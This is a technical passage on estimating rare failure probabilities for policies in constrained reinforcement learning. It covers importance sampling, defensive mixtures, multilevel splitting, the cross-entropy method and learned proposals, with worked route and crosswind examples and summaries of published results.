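The multiplier λ now rises by about $0.4\eta$ per batch while the policy is over budget, and the cost gradient it multiplies is nonzero. CPO's cost condition becomes $0.4 + 0.25\,\Delta \le 0$, so CPO takes a downward step in every batch. Previously, it took about twenty steps up for each step down. Clipping the cost gradient at 1 does no harm because its typical length is only 0.25.

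As the policy improves, accidents become rarer again. At $q = 0.1$, the batch contains about ten accidents and the error grows to 31%. Raising the simulated accident probability to 0.5 brings the error back to 14%.

The weight of 0.001 depends on the true accident probability, though, and anyone who knows that probability can multiply it by 10,000 and skip the simulation. Importance sampling is useful when engineers know how often a dangerous condition arises but not what the policy does in it. Suppose weather records show ice on one fast trip in 1,000, and the policy crashes on one icy trip in ten, which nobody knows yet. If the simulator puts ice on every fast trip, a tenth of those trips end in an accident, and each accident has a weight of 1/1,000. The cost estimate is the same as before, but engineers can now calculate the weight from the weather records and learn the crash rate on ice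 from the simulation.

The estimate is therefore only as accurate as the records. If ice is really present on one trip in 100, the estimated cost is ten times too low, no matter how many episodes the engineers simulate.

### The ideal proposal

The variance of one weighted cost is $\mathbb{E}_{\tilde p}[w^2C^2] - J_C^2$. The average of a square is never smaller than the square of the average, and the two are equal only if $wC$ is the same in every sampled episode. That constant has to be $J_C$, which gives the ideal proposal:

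$$\tilde p^*(\tau) = \frac{p_\theta(\tau)\,C(\tau)}{J_C}.$$

This sampling distribution produces only violations, each with probability proportional to its original probability times its cost. In the route example, every simulated episode would take the fast route and end in an accident. The weight would be $0.5/10{,}000 = 0.00005$, and each weighted cost would be exactly 0.5, so one episode would be enough to estimate the expected cost.

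But the formula contains $J_C$, the number the simulation is supposed to find. Drawing from this proposal also requires knowing in advance which episodes end in a violation and how much each one costs.

Even this ideal usually doesn't exist for a gradient, because different violations push the parameters in different directions and no positive weights can make their contributions equal. The proposal with the smallest total variance samples each episode in proportion to the product of its probability, its cost and the length of its score. The score changes with every policy update, so this proposal does too.

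A practical proposal can still imitate the ideal one. In their work on rare outputs of language models, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the error into two parts. If an event occurs with probability $r$ under the proposal, the relative variance of an estimate from $N$ episodes is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2}{r}\right].$$

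The first part shrinks as the event becomes common. In the second, $\chi^2$ measures how unevenly the proposal amplifies the different ways the event can happen, and is zero if all become more likely by the same factor. The route example has only one kind of accident, so $\chi^2 = 0$, and $r = 0.05$ gives the 14% calculated above. With several kinds, a proposal can make violations frequent and still give a poor estimate because it amplifies the wrong ones.

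### Rare conditions and rare actions

Some violations are rare because the environment seldom produces the conditions that cause them, such as ice, gusts of wind or server failures. A simulator can produce these conditions more often. Other violations are rare because the policy seldom takes the dangerous action. For example, if a policy drives the wrong way down a one-way street once in 10,000 trips, and this always causes a crash, changing the weather in the simulator won't produce more of these crashes.

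Here the data must come from a different policy, usually called the behaviour policy, which takes the dangerous action more often. If it does so on one trip in ten, the weight is again 0.001. The environment's probabilities cancel, so engineers need to know only how likely each policy was to choose the actions taken. Outside a simulator, however, the behaviour policy would cause a thousand times as many crashes.

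In *Data-Efficient Policy Evaluation Through Behavior Policy Search*, Hanna, Thomas and colleagues (2017) searched for good behaviour policies automatically. They proved that a zero-variance behaviour policy exists if all returns are positive and the environment is deterministic, but it depends on the unknown expected return. Their algorithm starts from a copy of the policy under evaluation and adjusts it by gradient descent on the variance. The update is the same as in REINFORCE, but with the squared weighted return in place of the return.

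When costs are rare, this search can stall at the first batch. If that batch contains no violation, every squared weighted cost is zero, so the gradient is zero and the behaviour policy does not change. Finding a better behaviour policy is then as hard as the original problem.

Yang and colleagues get around this with a surrogate, a score that is informative even when the event doesn't occur. They train a copy of a language model to produce outputs that score higher, with a penalty for departing too far from the original. In their main tests, the event was the appearance of a particular token (a word or part of a word), and the surrogate was the average log-probability that the copy assigned to that token. The outputs were 50 tokens long and came from GPT-2 Small, a model with about 120 million parameters. For events with probabilities between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-7}$, about 1,100 samples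 were enough to put 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the true probability, while ordinary sampling needed about 92 million. Counting the computation spent on training the copy, the advantage was still about 950-fold.

The advantage was much smaller when three tokens had to appear in any order. It reached 11-fold for the rarest such event, and ordinary sampling was more efficient for the four more common ones. These surrogates targeted the event directly, which would be hard to do for a failure such as an agent deleting the wrong database. The model also stayed fixed, whereas in constrained training the policy changes after every batch, so the proposal would need continual refitting.

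### Rare events that engineers already know

An early method for rare conditions comes from Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*. They assume that the rare event happens independently of the policy's actions, that engineers know its true probability $h$, and that the simulator lets them replace it with another value, $\tilde h$. Everything else about the environment can remain unknown. Their algorithm learns the value of each state as follows:

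1. Let the policy act, and trigger the rare event with probability $\tilde h$, which starts at 1/2.
2. Set the weight to $h/\tilde h$ if the event happened and to $(1-h)/(1-\tilde h)$ if it didn't.
3. Move the state's estimated value towards the weight times the sum of the reward and the discounted value of the next state.
4. Update $T$, the estimated part of the state's value that comes from rare events, or $U$, the part that comes from everything else.
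5. Set $\tilde h = |T|/(|T|+|U|)$, but keep it between a small number δ and $1-\delta$.

The simulator thus produces rare events in proportion to their share of the value. In the route example at λ = 1, accidents contribute $0.0001 \times 10{,}000 = 1$ to the value of the fast route, and its reward also contributes about 1, so the rule would make about half of all fast trips end in an accident.

Frank and colleagues prove that the estimates converge, whether they are stored in a table of states or computed as a linear function of state features. They first tested the algorithm on random processes with ten ordinary states and one rare state. At each step, the process had a 1 in 1,000 chance of entering the rare state, which gave a reward of about 10,000. Ordinary TD learning received 2,300 real steps for every step of the new algorithm, enough for a 90% chance of a rare event, but still had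 larger errors. The new algorithm did nearly as well as an older one that requires knowledge and control of every transition probability.

Their second test was a simulated telecommunications network linking ten cities, in which each link failed about once every four years. The algorithm raised the daily probability of a failure somewhere in the network to 0.155, as if each link failed every 54 days. Its estimates settled quickly, while those of ordinary TD learning fluctuated widely and took much longer to reach the same value.

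The correction depends on the true probability of failure. For this test, the paper gives 0.00896 as the natural daily probability that at least one of nine links fails, but if each link fails with probability 1/1,460, the result is about 0.0062. If the lower figure is right, weights based on the higher one overstate the cost of failures by nearly half.

Frank and colleagues evaluated a fixed policy. In *FIRE* (2022), Siew, Sharma and colleagues used the same weights in Q-learning, where the policy improves during training. They studied edge computing, in which servers at sites such as mobile phone base stations run jobs for nearby users. The policy decides where to run each user's service and whether to keep a backup on another server. The simulator triggers server failures more often than their natural rate of 0.01 per step, and the weights correct for the difference. Siew and colleagues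 prove that the table-based version converges to the optimal policy.

With nine sites and a failure cost of 15,000, the learned values in one state were about −15 for a backup on a different server, about −75 for no backup, and about −81 for a backup on the same server, where it fails along with the original. At the natural failure rate, the trained policies had lower average costs than Q-learning without importance sampling, although backups made normal operation more expensive in the larger setting.

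This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. At a failure rate of 0.01, ordinary Q-learning encounters a failure about every 100 steps and should eventually find the same solution. Siew and colleagues report that their baselines learned only uniform or random policies, which suggests the baselines hadn't finished learning.

### Learning the proposal along with the policy

Engineers don't always know which conditions are dangerous, so *OFFER*, by Ciosek and Whiteson (2017), trains the proposal together with the policy. The simulator exposes some environment variables, such as wind speed or friction, and the proposal is a distribution over them with parameters ψ. After each episode, the algorithm moves the policy along the weighted policy gradient and moves ψ in the direction that reduces the total variance of that gradient.

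Penalties in rare episodes can be a thousand times larger than ordinary ones, so a single step size for all policy parameters works badly. Ciosek and Whiteson give each parameter its own step size, based on an estimate of the objective's curvature. They avoid Adam for the policy because Adam's steps are not proportional to the gradient, which would complicate the search for a good proposal.

They prove convergence to a locally optimal policy under nine assumptions, including that the proposal gives every outcome a positive probability and that the policy parameters never leave a region around the optimum where the objective is well behaved. Under these assumptions, a poor proposal slows training but doesn't prevent convergence.

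Their main experiment modified Mountain Car so that in one episode out of 100, the landscape shifted and all penalties grew a thousandfold. If the car does equally badly in both landscapes, the rare episodes account for about 91% of the expected penalty. OFFER learned to sample them about 80% of the time when the policy had separate parameters for the two landscapes, and about 90% when it had to use the same ones for both. With separate parameters, an ordinary policy gradient method learned to handle normal episodes but made almost no overall progress, because those episodes hardly affect the average. In a second task, a simulated robot arm occasionally started close to a wall, and only OFFER learned to avoid hitting it. All results were averages over 48 runs.

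These penalties were part of the reward, and there was no budget, but the weighted gradient would work equally well as $\hat g_C$ in a Lagrangian method. Rarity is a more serious obstacle, because accidents in the route example are much rarer than one episode in 100. OFFER makes sampled episodes more likely in proportion to their squared weighted contribution to the gradient. If it started from the true accident probability in the route example, only accident-free trips would contribute until the first accident, and the proposal would make accidents even rarer. Frank and colleagues avoid this by starting at $\tilde h = 1/2$, which they can do because they know what the rare event is.

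In *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures*, Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026) treat this start-up problem as a separate task. They first search for the region where failures occur, then fit a proposal to it. They study failures that depend on normally distributed inputs, and they do not train a policy. The cross-entropy method instead approaches the failures in stages, and a learned failure predictor can also supply a first proposal.

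*Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replays stored extreme samples more often. Replaying stored accidents cannot replace sampling from a proposal distribution, which produces new accidents in new circumstances.

### Weights that multiply over time

The route example has a single moment of danger. In a longer task, the simulator may change the probabilities at every step, and the episode's weight is then the product of the weights of all its steps.

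Suppose a dangerous gust of wind can strike at each of 100 steps, and the simulator raises its probability from 0.0001 to 0.1 per step. The average squared weight of one step is

$$\frac{0.0001^2}{0.1} + \frac{0.9999^2}{0.9} \approx 1.111.$$

Over 100 steps this becomes about 37,000, compared with 1 for ordinary sampling. In reality, 99% of episodes have no gust. In the simulator, such an episode occurs about once in 38,000 runs and has a weight of about 37,000. A batch of 1,000 will almost certainly contain none, so the weighted average reward will be close to zero.

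The cost estimate is less fragile because it depends only on the episodes with a cost, but a large enough alteration makes it inaccurate too. Suppose every gust causes an accident and ends the episode. With 1,000 episodes, the accuracy of the estimated accident probability depends on the simulated gust probability as follows.

| Gust probability per step | Episodes with an accident | Relative error |
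|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 (true value) | 1% | 32% |
| 0.02 | 87% | 2.4% |
| 0.1 | nearly 100% | 58% |

Raising the probability moderately is very effective, but raising it to 0.1 is worse than leaving it unchanged. About half of the real accidents happen after step 50, and at 0.1 only about five of the 1,000 simulated episodes last that long. Those few episodes have large weights, so they determine much of the result. Causing a single gust at a randomly chosen step would work even better, because every accident would then have a weight of about 0.01.

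Altered actions have the same problem. Yang and colleagues note that even small differences at individual tokens can add up to highly variable weights over a long output, so they apply their penalty at every token.

One-step updates avoid the product of weights. In the basic algorithm of Siew and colleagues, each update covers a single transition and uses only that transition's weight. This prevents exploding weights, but the estimate then depends on the critic's predictions to account for distant accidents, so errors in those predictions affect the estimate too.

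### Failures that the proposal misses

Large weights at least give a warning when they appear. A proposal that overlooks one kind of failure often gives none.

Suppose half of the accidents on the fast route are caused by ice and half by brake failure, so each kind has a probability of 0.00005 per fast trip. The engineers think only of ice and raise the probability of ice accidents to 0.1, leaving brake failures at their natural rate. At $q = 0.5$, a batch of 1,000 episodes contains about 50 ice accidents, each with a weight of 0.0005, which give an estimated cost of 0.25. In 39 batches out of 40, no brake accident occurs. The 95% confidence interval from a typical batch runs from about 0.18 to 0.32, which excludes the true cost of 0.5.

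The estimator is still unbiased because one batch in 40 contains a brake accident, which adds 10 to that batch's estimate. But an engineer who looks at only a few batches will probably see estimates that are stable and precise but wrong.

Diagnostics based on the weights don't detect the problem. A common one is the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, which falls when a few large weights dominate. All 50 ice accidents have the same weight, so the effective sample size among the observed accidents is 50, the highest possible value. Yang and colleagues warn that this measure can remain high even when the true variance is arbitrarily large, because some failures are missing from the sample. They also observed that when their penalty was too weak, the proposal concentrated on the outputs the surrogate favoured most, and the estimated probabilities fell far below the true values.

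### Defensive mixtures and clipped weights

A defensive mixture draws a fraction α of the episodes from the true distribution and the rest from the proposal. The weight becomes

$$w(\tau) = \frac{p_\theta(\tau)}{(1-\alpha)\,\tilde p(\tau) + \alpha\,p_\theta(\tau)} \le \frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

Every episode that can really happen now has a positive probability, so the support condition holds automatically. The bound on the weight also limits the noise:

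$$\mathbb{E}\big[w^2C^2\big] = \mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}\big[w\,C^2\big] \le \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}\big[C^2\big].$$

With α = 0.1, the average squared weight in the gust example can't exceed 10, compared with about 37,000 before. Only a tenth of the batch goes to ordinary episodes, so the route example would still have about 45 accidents per batch instead of 50.

Frank and colleagues limit $\tilde h$ for a similar purpose. A defensive mixture bounds the weight of the whole episode, but their limits bound the weight of each step, and the product of 100 bounded weights can still be enormous.

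Sampling from the mixture does not find overlooked failures any faster. Suppose the original proposal excludes brake failures. With α = 0.1, each batch has 100 ordinary episodes, and a brake accident appears in about one batch in 400. That accident has a weight of 10 and adds 100 to its batch's estimated cost. The long-run average is correct, but the estimate from each of the other 399 batches is still about 0.25. Lorek and colleagues constrain their own proposals to have finite variance, but they note that finite variance alone does not guarantee stable results from a fixed number of samples.

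Another common safeguard is to clip the weights, replacing $w$ by $\min(w, c)$ for some limit $c$. This reduces noise at the price of a bias:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tilde p}\big[\min(w,c)\,C\big] - J_C = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde p}\big[\max(w-c,\,0)\,C\big].$$

Costs are never negative, so clipping the weights can only lower the estimated cost. In the gust example with a simulated probability of 0.1, clipping at 1 reduces the random error from 58% to about 13% of the true value, but it also makes the estimate 25% too low on average. Collecting more episodes doesn't correct this bias.

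Clipping also reduces the estimated cost of the failures that the proposal undersamples, because they have the largest weights. In the mixture just described, ice accidents have tiny weights, so clipping at 1 does not change them. Brake accidents lose nine tenths of their weight, and the average estimate falls from 0.5 to 0.275. A policy whose clipped estimate equals the budget of 0.1 then has a true expected cost of about 0.18.

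## Reaching rare failures in stages by simulation

In the four-stage accident described earlier, the car skids, leaves its lane, fails to recover and hits the barrier. Each stage has a probability of 1 in 10. Estimating the stages separately is efficient but requires starting some simulations in the middle of a skid. Staged methods collect these starting points from ordinary trips that happened to get partway to an accident.

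Let $F_1, \dots, F_m$ be the stages, each of which can happen only if the one before it has happened. The last stage, $F_m$, is the accident, and

$$P(F_m) = P(F_1)\,P(F_2 \mid F_1)\cdots P(F_m \mid F_{m-1}).$$

### Multilevel splitting

On the fast route, multilevel splitting works as follows:

1. Simulate 1,000 trips. Whenever a car skids, save the complete state of the simulator. About 100 cars skid.
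2. Run 1,000 simulations from the saved skids, about ten from each, with new random events from that moment on. Save the state of every car that leaves its lane, again about 100.
3. Do the same from the saved lane departures, and then from the failed recoveries.
4. Multiply the four observed fractions.

If all the simulations in a stage are independent, the stage's fraction has a relative variance of $0.9/(1{,}000 \times 0.1) = 0.009$. The four variances add up to 0.036, so the relative error of the product is $\sqrt{0.036}$, or about 19%. Simulating 4,000 ordinary trips instead gives an error of about 160%, and two times out of three it produces no accidents. Ordinary sampling needs about 280,000 trips to reach a 19% error.

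The number of stages has only a modest effect on the error. With 4,000 simulations in total, the error is 31% with two stages of probability 0.01 and 21% with thirteen stages of probability about 0.5. *Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities* (2011) finds that stage probabilities from 0.1 to 0.3 are about equally efficient.

Few real tasks have such obvious stages. Adaptive splitting instead scores every simulation by how close it came to failure, sets the first threshold so that the top 10% pass, and continues from those. Choosing thresholds from the simulation results introduces a small bias, which *Estimation of Failure Probabilities via Local Subset Approximations* (2020) describes as negligible compared with the random error.

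Restarting also works only if events after the saved moment are still random. If all the randomness is in the starting conditions, such as the friction of the road, a restarted trip ends the same way every time. Subset simulation instead copies the starting conditions of the trips that passed the threshold and changes each copy slightly at random. It rejects any change that takes the trip back below the threshold, and accepts the others at rates that keep the conditions realistically distributed.

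The copies resemble one another, so they contain less information than independent simulations. With $N$ simulations per stage and a stage probability of $p_0$, the squared relative error is approximately

$$\frac{m(1-p_0)}{N p_0}\,(1+\gamma),$$

where γ measures this dependence and is zero for independent simulations. The effect can be large. In an example from *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (2015), failure has a probability of $1.27 \times 10^{-10}$. Over 100 runs the average estimate was close, at $1.18 \times 10^{-10}$, but the relative error of a single run was 74%. With 3,000 samples per level, the formula gives about 17% if γ is zero. Even so, ordinary sampling would need about 14 billion simulations to do as well as the actual runs.

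### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method also approaches failure in stages, but its product is a proposal distribution. It goes through these steps:

1. Draw disturbances, such as gusts of wind, from the current proposal and run the policy with them.
2. Rank the episodes by how close they came to failure.
3. Set a threshold that the worst 10% pass. If more than 10% actually fail, use failure itself as the threshold.
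4. Refit the proposal to the episodes beyond the threshold, counting each according to its importance weight.
5. Repeat with the new proposal. Once the threshold has reached failure, estimate the failure probability with importance weights.

Suppose a crosswind follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the car crashes if the wind exceeds 3.72, which has a probability of 1 in 10,000. The proposal is a normal distribution with the same spread and an adjustable mean. Refitting it then amounts to taking the weighted average of the winds beyond the threshold. With enough samples per round, the method proceeds like this:

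| Round | Mean of the proposal | Threshold | Episodes that crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.28 | 0.01% |
| 2 | 1.75 | 3.04 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 3.32 | 3.72 | 34% |
| 4 | 3.96 | 3.72 | 59% |

With 1,000 episodes in the last round, the estimate of the crash probability has a relative error of about 6.5%, compared with 19% from splitting. The lower error depends on knowing the probability of each wind speed and on choosing a family of distributions that suits the failures, as a shifted normal distribution does well here.

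A poorly chosen proposal distribution can miss failures. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) tests the method on a two-dimensional problem with three separate failure regions. A proposal that rarely produced extreme values missed the third region and gave biased estimates, while one with heavier tails did significantly better.

### The need for a graded score

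Splitting and the cross-entropy method both have to rank episodes that did not fail. If the simulator outputs only "failed" or "not failed", all 1,000 episodes in a typical first batch are tied. Splitting then has no intermediate threshold, so it becomes ordinary sampling. The cross-entropy method either refits its proposal to an arbitrary 10% of the episodes, which leaves the proposal roughly unchanged, or has no failures to fit. It stalls for the same reason that a constraint gradient vanishes in a batch without accidents.

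In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018), a simulated humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes after 300,000 episodes of training. Learning to predict its falls from its own episodes would therefore have taken far more episodes than the training did.

A common remedy is to soften the condition. Rose, Mair and Garrahan (2020), in *A reinforcement learning approach to rare trajectory sampling*, study random walks that must end where they started. They replace this requirement with a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the start and end points, so a walk that ends two steps away is penalized less than one that ends twenty steps away. This works only when such a distance can be measured. If the simulation records only whether the condition was met, as 0 or 1, a smooth function of that record still takes only two values.

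*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) estimates the probability that a language model's top choice for the next token is a particular rare one. It uses a natural graded score, the model's internal rating of that token minus its rating of the best alternative, which shows how close the token came to being the top choice even when it wasn't. A harmful action that takes hundreds of steps has no equally obvious score.

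The score also has to guide the stages toward the real failures. *Estimation of Failure Probabilities via Local Subset Approximations* notes that subset simulation assumes the intermediate regions gradually take the shape of the true failure region. If engineers score trips by how badly the car skids, the early stages select skidding cars and will usually miss accidents caused by a burst tyre, just as the proposal that produced only ice missed brake failures.

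### Proposals learned by reinforcement learning

A single distribution of disturbances is often too crude, because the most dangerous push depends on the situation. A gust from the left matters most when the car is already drifting right. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, therefore train a second policy that chooses disturbances according to the current state. If the system responds deterministically to each disturbance $x$, the ideal choice in state $s$ is

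$$q^*(x \mid s) = \frac{Q(s,x)\,p(x \mid s)}{V(s)},$$

where $p(x \mid s)$ is the natural probability of the disturbance, $V(s)$ is the probability of failure from this state, and $Q(s,x)$ is that probability after the disturbance. These are the values that an exact cost critic would supply if every failure cost 1.

One version of their method, PG-AIS, learns the proposal by policy gradient and tightens the failure threshold gradually, as the cross-entropy method does. The other learns $Q$ and derives the proposal from it. Corso and colleagues tested both on a controller that balances an upright pendulum against random pushes for 20 time steps. With continuous pushes, the controller failed about twice in 100,000 episodes. They repeated each test ten times with 50,000 simulations per run, enough for ordinary sampling to produce one failure on average.

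Ordinary sampling was off by 103% on average and the cross-entropy method by 52%. PG-AIS with a single proposal did no better, with an error of 51%, because it learned to push the pendulum over on one side only and missed about half of the failures. With two proposals, each specialised in one side and the error fell to 10%. The version that learned $Q$ had an error of 30%. An error of 10% is about the smallest this test can detect, because the reference value came from five million ordinary simulations with only about 100 failures. A defensive mixture did not help. In early trials, both methods failed when many disturbances had to be chosen at each step.

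*Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) introduces Accelerated Policy Evaluation (APE), which updates the proposal after every time step rather than at the end of each episode. APE learns the failure probability $v(s)$ of each state by temporal-difference learning and makes disturbances more likely if they lead to states with a higher $v$. Since $v$ serves as the score, APE doesn't need a hand-made one, but it can learn $v$ only after failures have occurred. For their rarest event, Xu and colleagues started APE from a distribution that already made failures more common.

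The table-based version provably converges. In a small grid world where the agent failed in about 0.4% of episodes, the method settled on the right value after an average of 552 episodes, while ordinary sampling took 19,306.

The evidence for the continuous-state version is weaker. In its hardest test, a car turned left across the path of another vehicle and crashed with a probability of 1.70 in a million. APE converged within about 1,000 episodes, whereas ordinary sampling would need 1.76 million for a 95% chance of even one crash. But over five runs, APE's estimates averaged 2.78 in a million, with a standard deviation of 2.88 in a million. Ordinary sampling and a cross-entropy baseline with discretised states both returned zero every time. Those zeros have a lower root-mean-square error than APE's estimates (1.70 against 3.07 in a million), but this mainly shows that the measure is unsuitable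 for rare failures.

On a simulated lunar lander that failed in 0.13% of episodes, APE's estimates had about three times the standard deviation of those from ordinary sampling. Xu and colleagues claim a lower variance in this test, but their table shows a higher one. APE is good at producing failures, which made up 75% of its episodes in the hardest test, but less reliable at estimating their probability.

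*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) tests a successor, SPAIS, on four systems. SPAIS keeps a set of simulated episodes, replaces them at random with new ones that are more typical of failures, and repeatedly fits a neural network proposal to the set. It also smooths the boundary between failure and safety, because otherwise it would reject nearly every new episode at the start. The table gives the average absolute error as a percentage of the true failure probability, over ten trials of 50,000 simulations.

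| System | Ordinary sampling | Cross-entropy | PG-AIS | SPAIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 20 steps | 81% | 53% | 47% | 6% |
| Car at a crosswalk, 100 steps | 28% | 22% | 41% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance, 40 steps | 54% | 26% | 91% | 18% |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance, 200 steps | 74% | 113% | 94% | 9% |

PG-AIS was worse than ordinary sampling on three of the four systems. Its 47% on the pendulum resembles Corso and colleagues' result with one proposal, so the comparison may understate how well PG-AIS can perform. SPAIS was the most accurate on all four. However, these failures had probabilities of 2 to 7 in 100,000, and much rarer ones could be harder.

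More recent work extends staged methods to other systems. *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) describes a growing use of normalizing flows, which are neural networks that can represent complicated proposal distributions. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) applies splitting to communication networks.

Parulekar and Liu applied adaptive splitting to language models with one, two and four layers, for events with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Their method varies the model's internal activations instead of its input text, which avoids searching through discrete words but requires a fitted distribution of realistic activations. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, it beat every earlier method on two of the models and tied with the best earlier method on the third. When underestimates counted much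 more, an older method did better because it tended to overestimate. The second comparison is arguably more relevant to a cost limit, since an underestimated cost lets the policy exceed the limit.

### Using staged simulation during training

All of these estimates concern a fixed policy, whereas constrained training needs a new cost estimate and gradient after each update. If every violation costs $s$ and has probability $p$, the gradient is

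$$\nabla J_C = s\,p\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log p_\theta(\tau) \mid \text{violation}\big].$$

Splitting can provide both unknown parts, because the product of its fractions estimates $p$ and its last stage produces a sample of accidents. In the route example at $q = 0.5$, $sp$ is 0.5 and every accident has a score of 0.5, so their product is 0.25, the correct gradient.

The accidents are not independent, however. In the four-stage example, about 100 simulations end at the barrier, but they come from only about 40 of the original skids. The gradient for decisions made before the skid is therefore estimated from about 40 distinct cases. This estimate is far better than one from a batch without accidents, but noisier than one from about 100 independent accidents.

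How often the proposal must be relearned depends on how the policy's failures change. In the route example, the danger of the fast route does not depend on $q$, so one good proposal would work throughout training. In the crosswind example, suppose an update lets the car withstand winds of up to 4.2. The crash probability falls from 100 to about 13 in a million, but 40% of episodes still crash under the old proposal. With 1,000 episodes, the estimate's error rises only from 6.5% to about 7%. But if the policy learns to handle crosswinds and begins to brake too late on wet roads, the old proposal will keep producing crosswinds and miss the new failures.

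Starting afresh after each policy update would take many simulations. Delecki and colleagues used 50,000 per estimate, so 1,000 updates would take 50 million. Splitting has no fitted proposal to carry over, and its saved states come from the old policy, so the stages have to be run again after each update. In the four-stage example, this adds 4,000 simulations per update to the usual batch of 1,000.

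Xu and colleagues leave training to future work. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, did train a policy and its proposal together, and they report the cost. In their method, RePULSe, a second language model learns to produce outputs that a reward model rates badly, and the main model learns to make those outputs less likely. Each step needs samples from both models, which roughly doubles the computation. (CeSoR, an earlier method for training on the worst outcomes, uses cross-entropy sampling for a similar purpose.)

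For a fair comparison, Zhao and colleagues gave every method the same number of samples, so RePULSe made half as many policy updates. In a small test with two-token outputs, where they could calculate the exact probability of a swear word, standard methods reduced it quickly at first and then hardly at all. RePULSe kept reducing it to a much lower level, with nearly the same average reward. With models of 135 million and about 1 billion parameters, it also achieved a better balance between average performance and avoiding bad outputs. In limited tests, aiming the proposal at the original model's bad outputs worked less well than aiming it at the current model's, which supports relearning the proposal as the model changes. A hard threshold for bad outputs also did worse than a graded score, perhaps because some batches contained no outputs below the threshold.

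The doubled computation helps mainly late in training. When the main model still had much to learn, standard methods with twice as many passes over the data performed much better. Zhao and colleagues also expect the proposal to learn more slowly if the original model rarely produces bad outputs, as is the case with rare catastrophes. Their evaluation of the smaller model used 50,000 outputs per training run, too few to measure a one-in-a-million failure.

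RePULSe does not enforce a budget either. With a hard threshold, its extra term would follow $\nabla \log p = \nabla p / p$, where $p$ is the failure probability. For the same relative change in $p$, the term is equally large whether failures occur once in ten outputs or once in a million. Multiplying it by $sp$ would give the gradient of expected cost, and $p$ could be estimated by averaging the importance weights over all samples, with non-failures counted as zero.

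## Searching for scenarios in which the policy fails

Engineers who suspect that a policy is dangerous can use failure search to find one example of an accident and learn what goes wrong. The searcher chooses the conditions of each test, such as the weather or the shape of the road, and stops at the first failure. Risk estimation instead measures how often the policy fails under the conditions it will meet in use. Adversarial training adds the failures found by a search to the training data.

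Searching for a failure usually takes far fewer tests than estimating the risk, because a search needs no importance weights and can ignore every kind of failure except one. For the same reason, finding a failure reveals little about risk. Suppose a search finds that the car crashes on one icy trip in ten. The search would take the same number of tests however rare ice is, but the risk depends on how often ice occurs. If there is ice on one fast trip in 1,000, the accident probability is 1 in 10,000 per fast trip, and the policy can take the fast route in up to 10% of episodes without exceeding the budget. If there is ice on only one fast trip in 100,000, the policy could always take the fast route and still have an expected cost of 0.01, a tenth of the budget.

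A search that finds no failures is also hard to interpret. The rule of three does not apply when the searcher chose the conditions for the episodes, because the searcher may have looked in the wrong places.

### A failure predictor trained on weaker agents

Uesato and colleagues carried out both tasks on the same agents. One agent drove a simulated racing car and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled the simulated humanoid mentioned earlier, which had to stay on its feet. The testers could choose the starting condition (the shape of the track or the humanoid's initial pose) but not the random events that followed.

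Their method relies on a predictor $f(x)$, which estimates the probability that the agent fails from starting condition $x$. The fully trained humanoid fell too rarely to provide training examples, so they used failures already recorded earlier in training, when the agent was weaker. This required no extra data collection. They left out data from the very beginning of training, when the agents failed constantly. The predictor is a neural network that receives the starting condition, the stage of training and, where relevant, the amount of random noise added to the agent's actions.

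To search for a failure on the humanoid, the method draws 10,000 random poses, runs the agent from the pose with the highest predicted failure probability, and repeats this with new poses until the humanoid falls. For the car, it draws 1,000 tracks at a time. Drawing new candidates each time gives some protection when the predictor is badly wrong about the candidate it ranks highest.

The table gives the number of episodes each task required. The search figures are medians over five agents. Risk estimates had to be within a factor of three of the true probability in 95% of runs.

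| Task | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Find a failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Estimate the risk, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Estimate the risk, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

On the humanoid, the predictor made the search for failures about 3,100 times more efficient, but risk estimation only 34 times more efficient. On the driving task, the factors were 198 and about 14. Most of the gain disappears in risk estimation, where the tester has to cover all the ways of failing and weight them correctly.

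The guided search was also faster in wall-clock time. Random testing took 77 hours on average to make the humanoid fall, and the guided search took 6 minutes. The search was still 61 times faster when the 70 minutes spent training the predictor were included. Random testing would have needed more than 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, more than the agent's entire training used.

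### Why the best proposal uses a square root

For risk estimation, the best proposal does not simply favour the most dangerous starts. Let $p(x)$ be the natural probability of a start, $\tilde p(x)$ its probability under the proposal, and let every failure cost 1. The variance of the estimate depends on

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tilde p}\big[w^2C\big] = \sum_x \frac{p(x)^2 f(x)}{\tilde p(x)} \ \ge\ \Big(\sum_x p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}\Big)^2.$$

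This is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, with equality when $\tilde p(x)$ is proportional to $p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$. If the humanoid is 100 times as likely to fall from one pose as from another, the proposal should multiply the first pose's frequency by a factor only 10 times as large as the second's.

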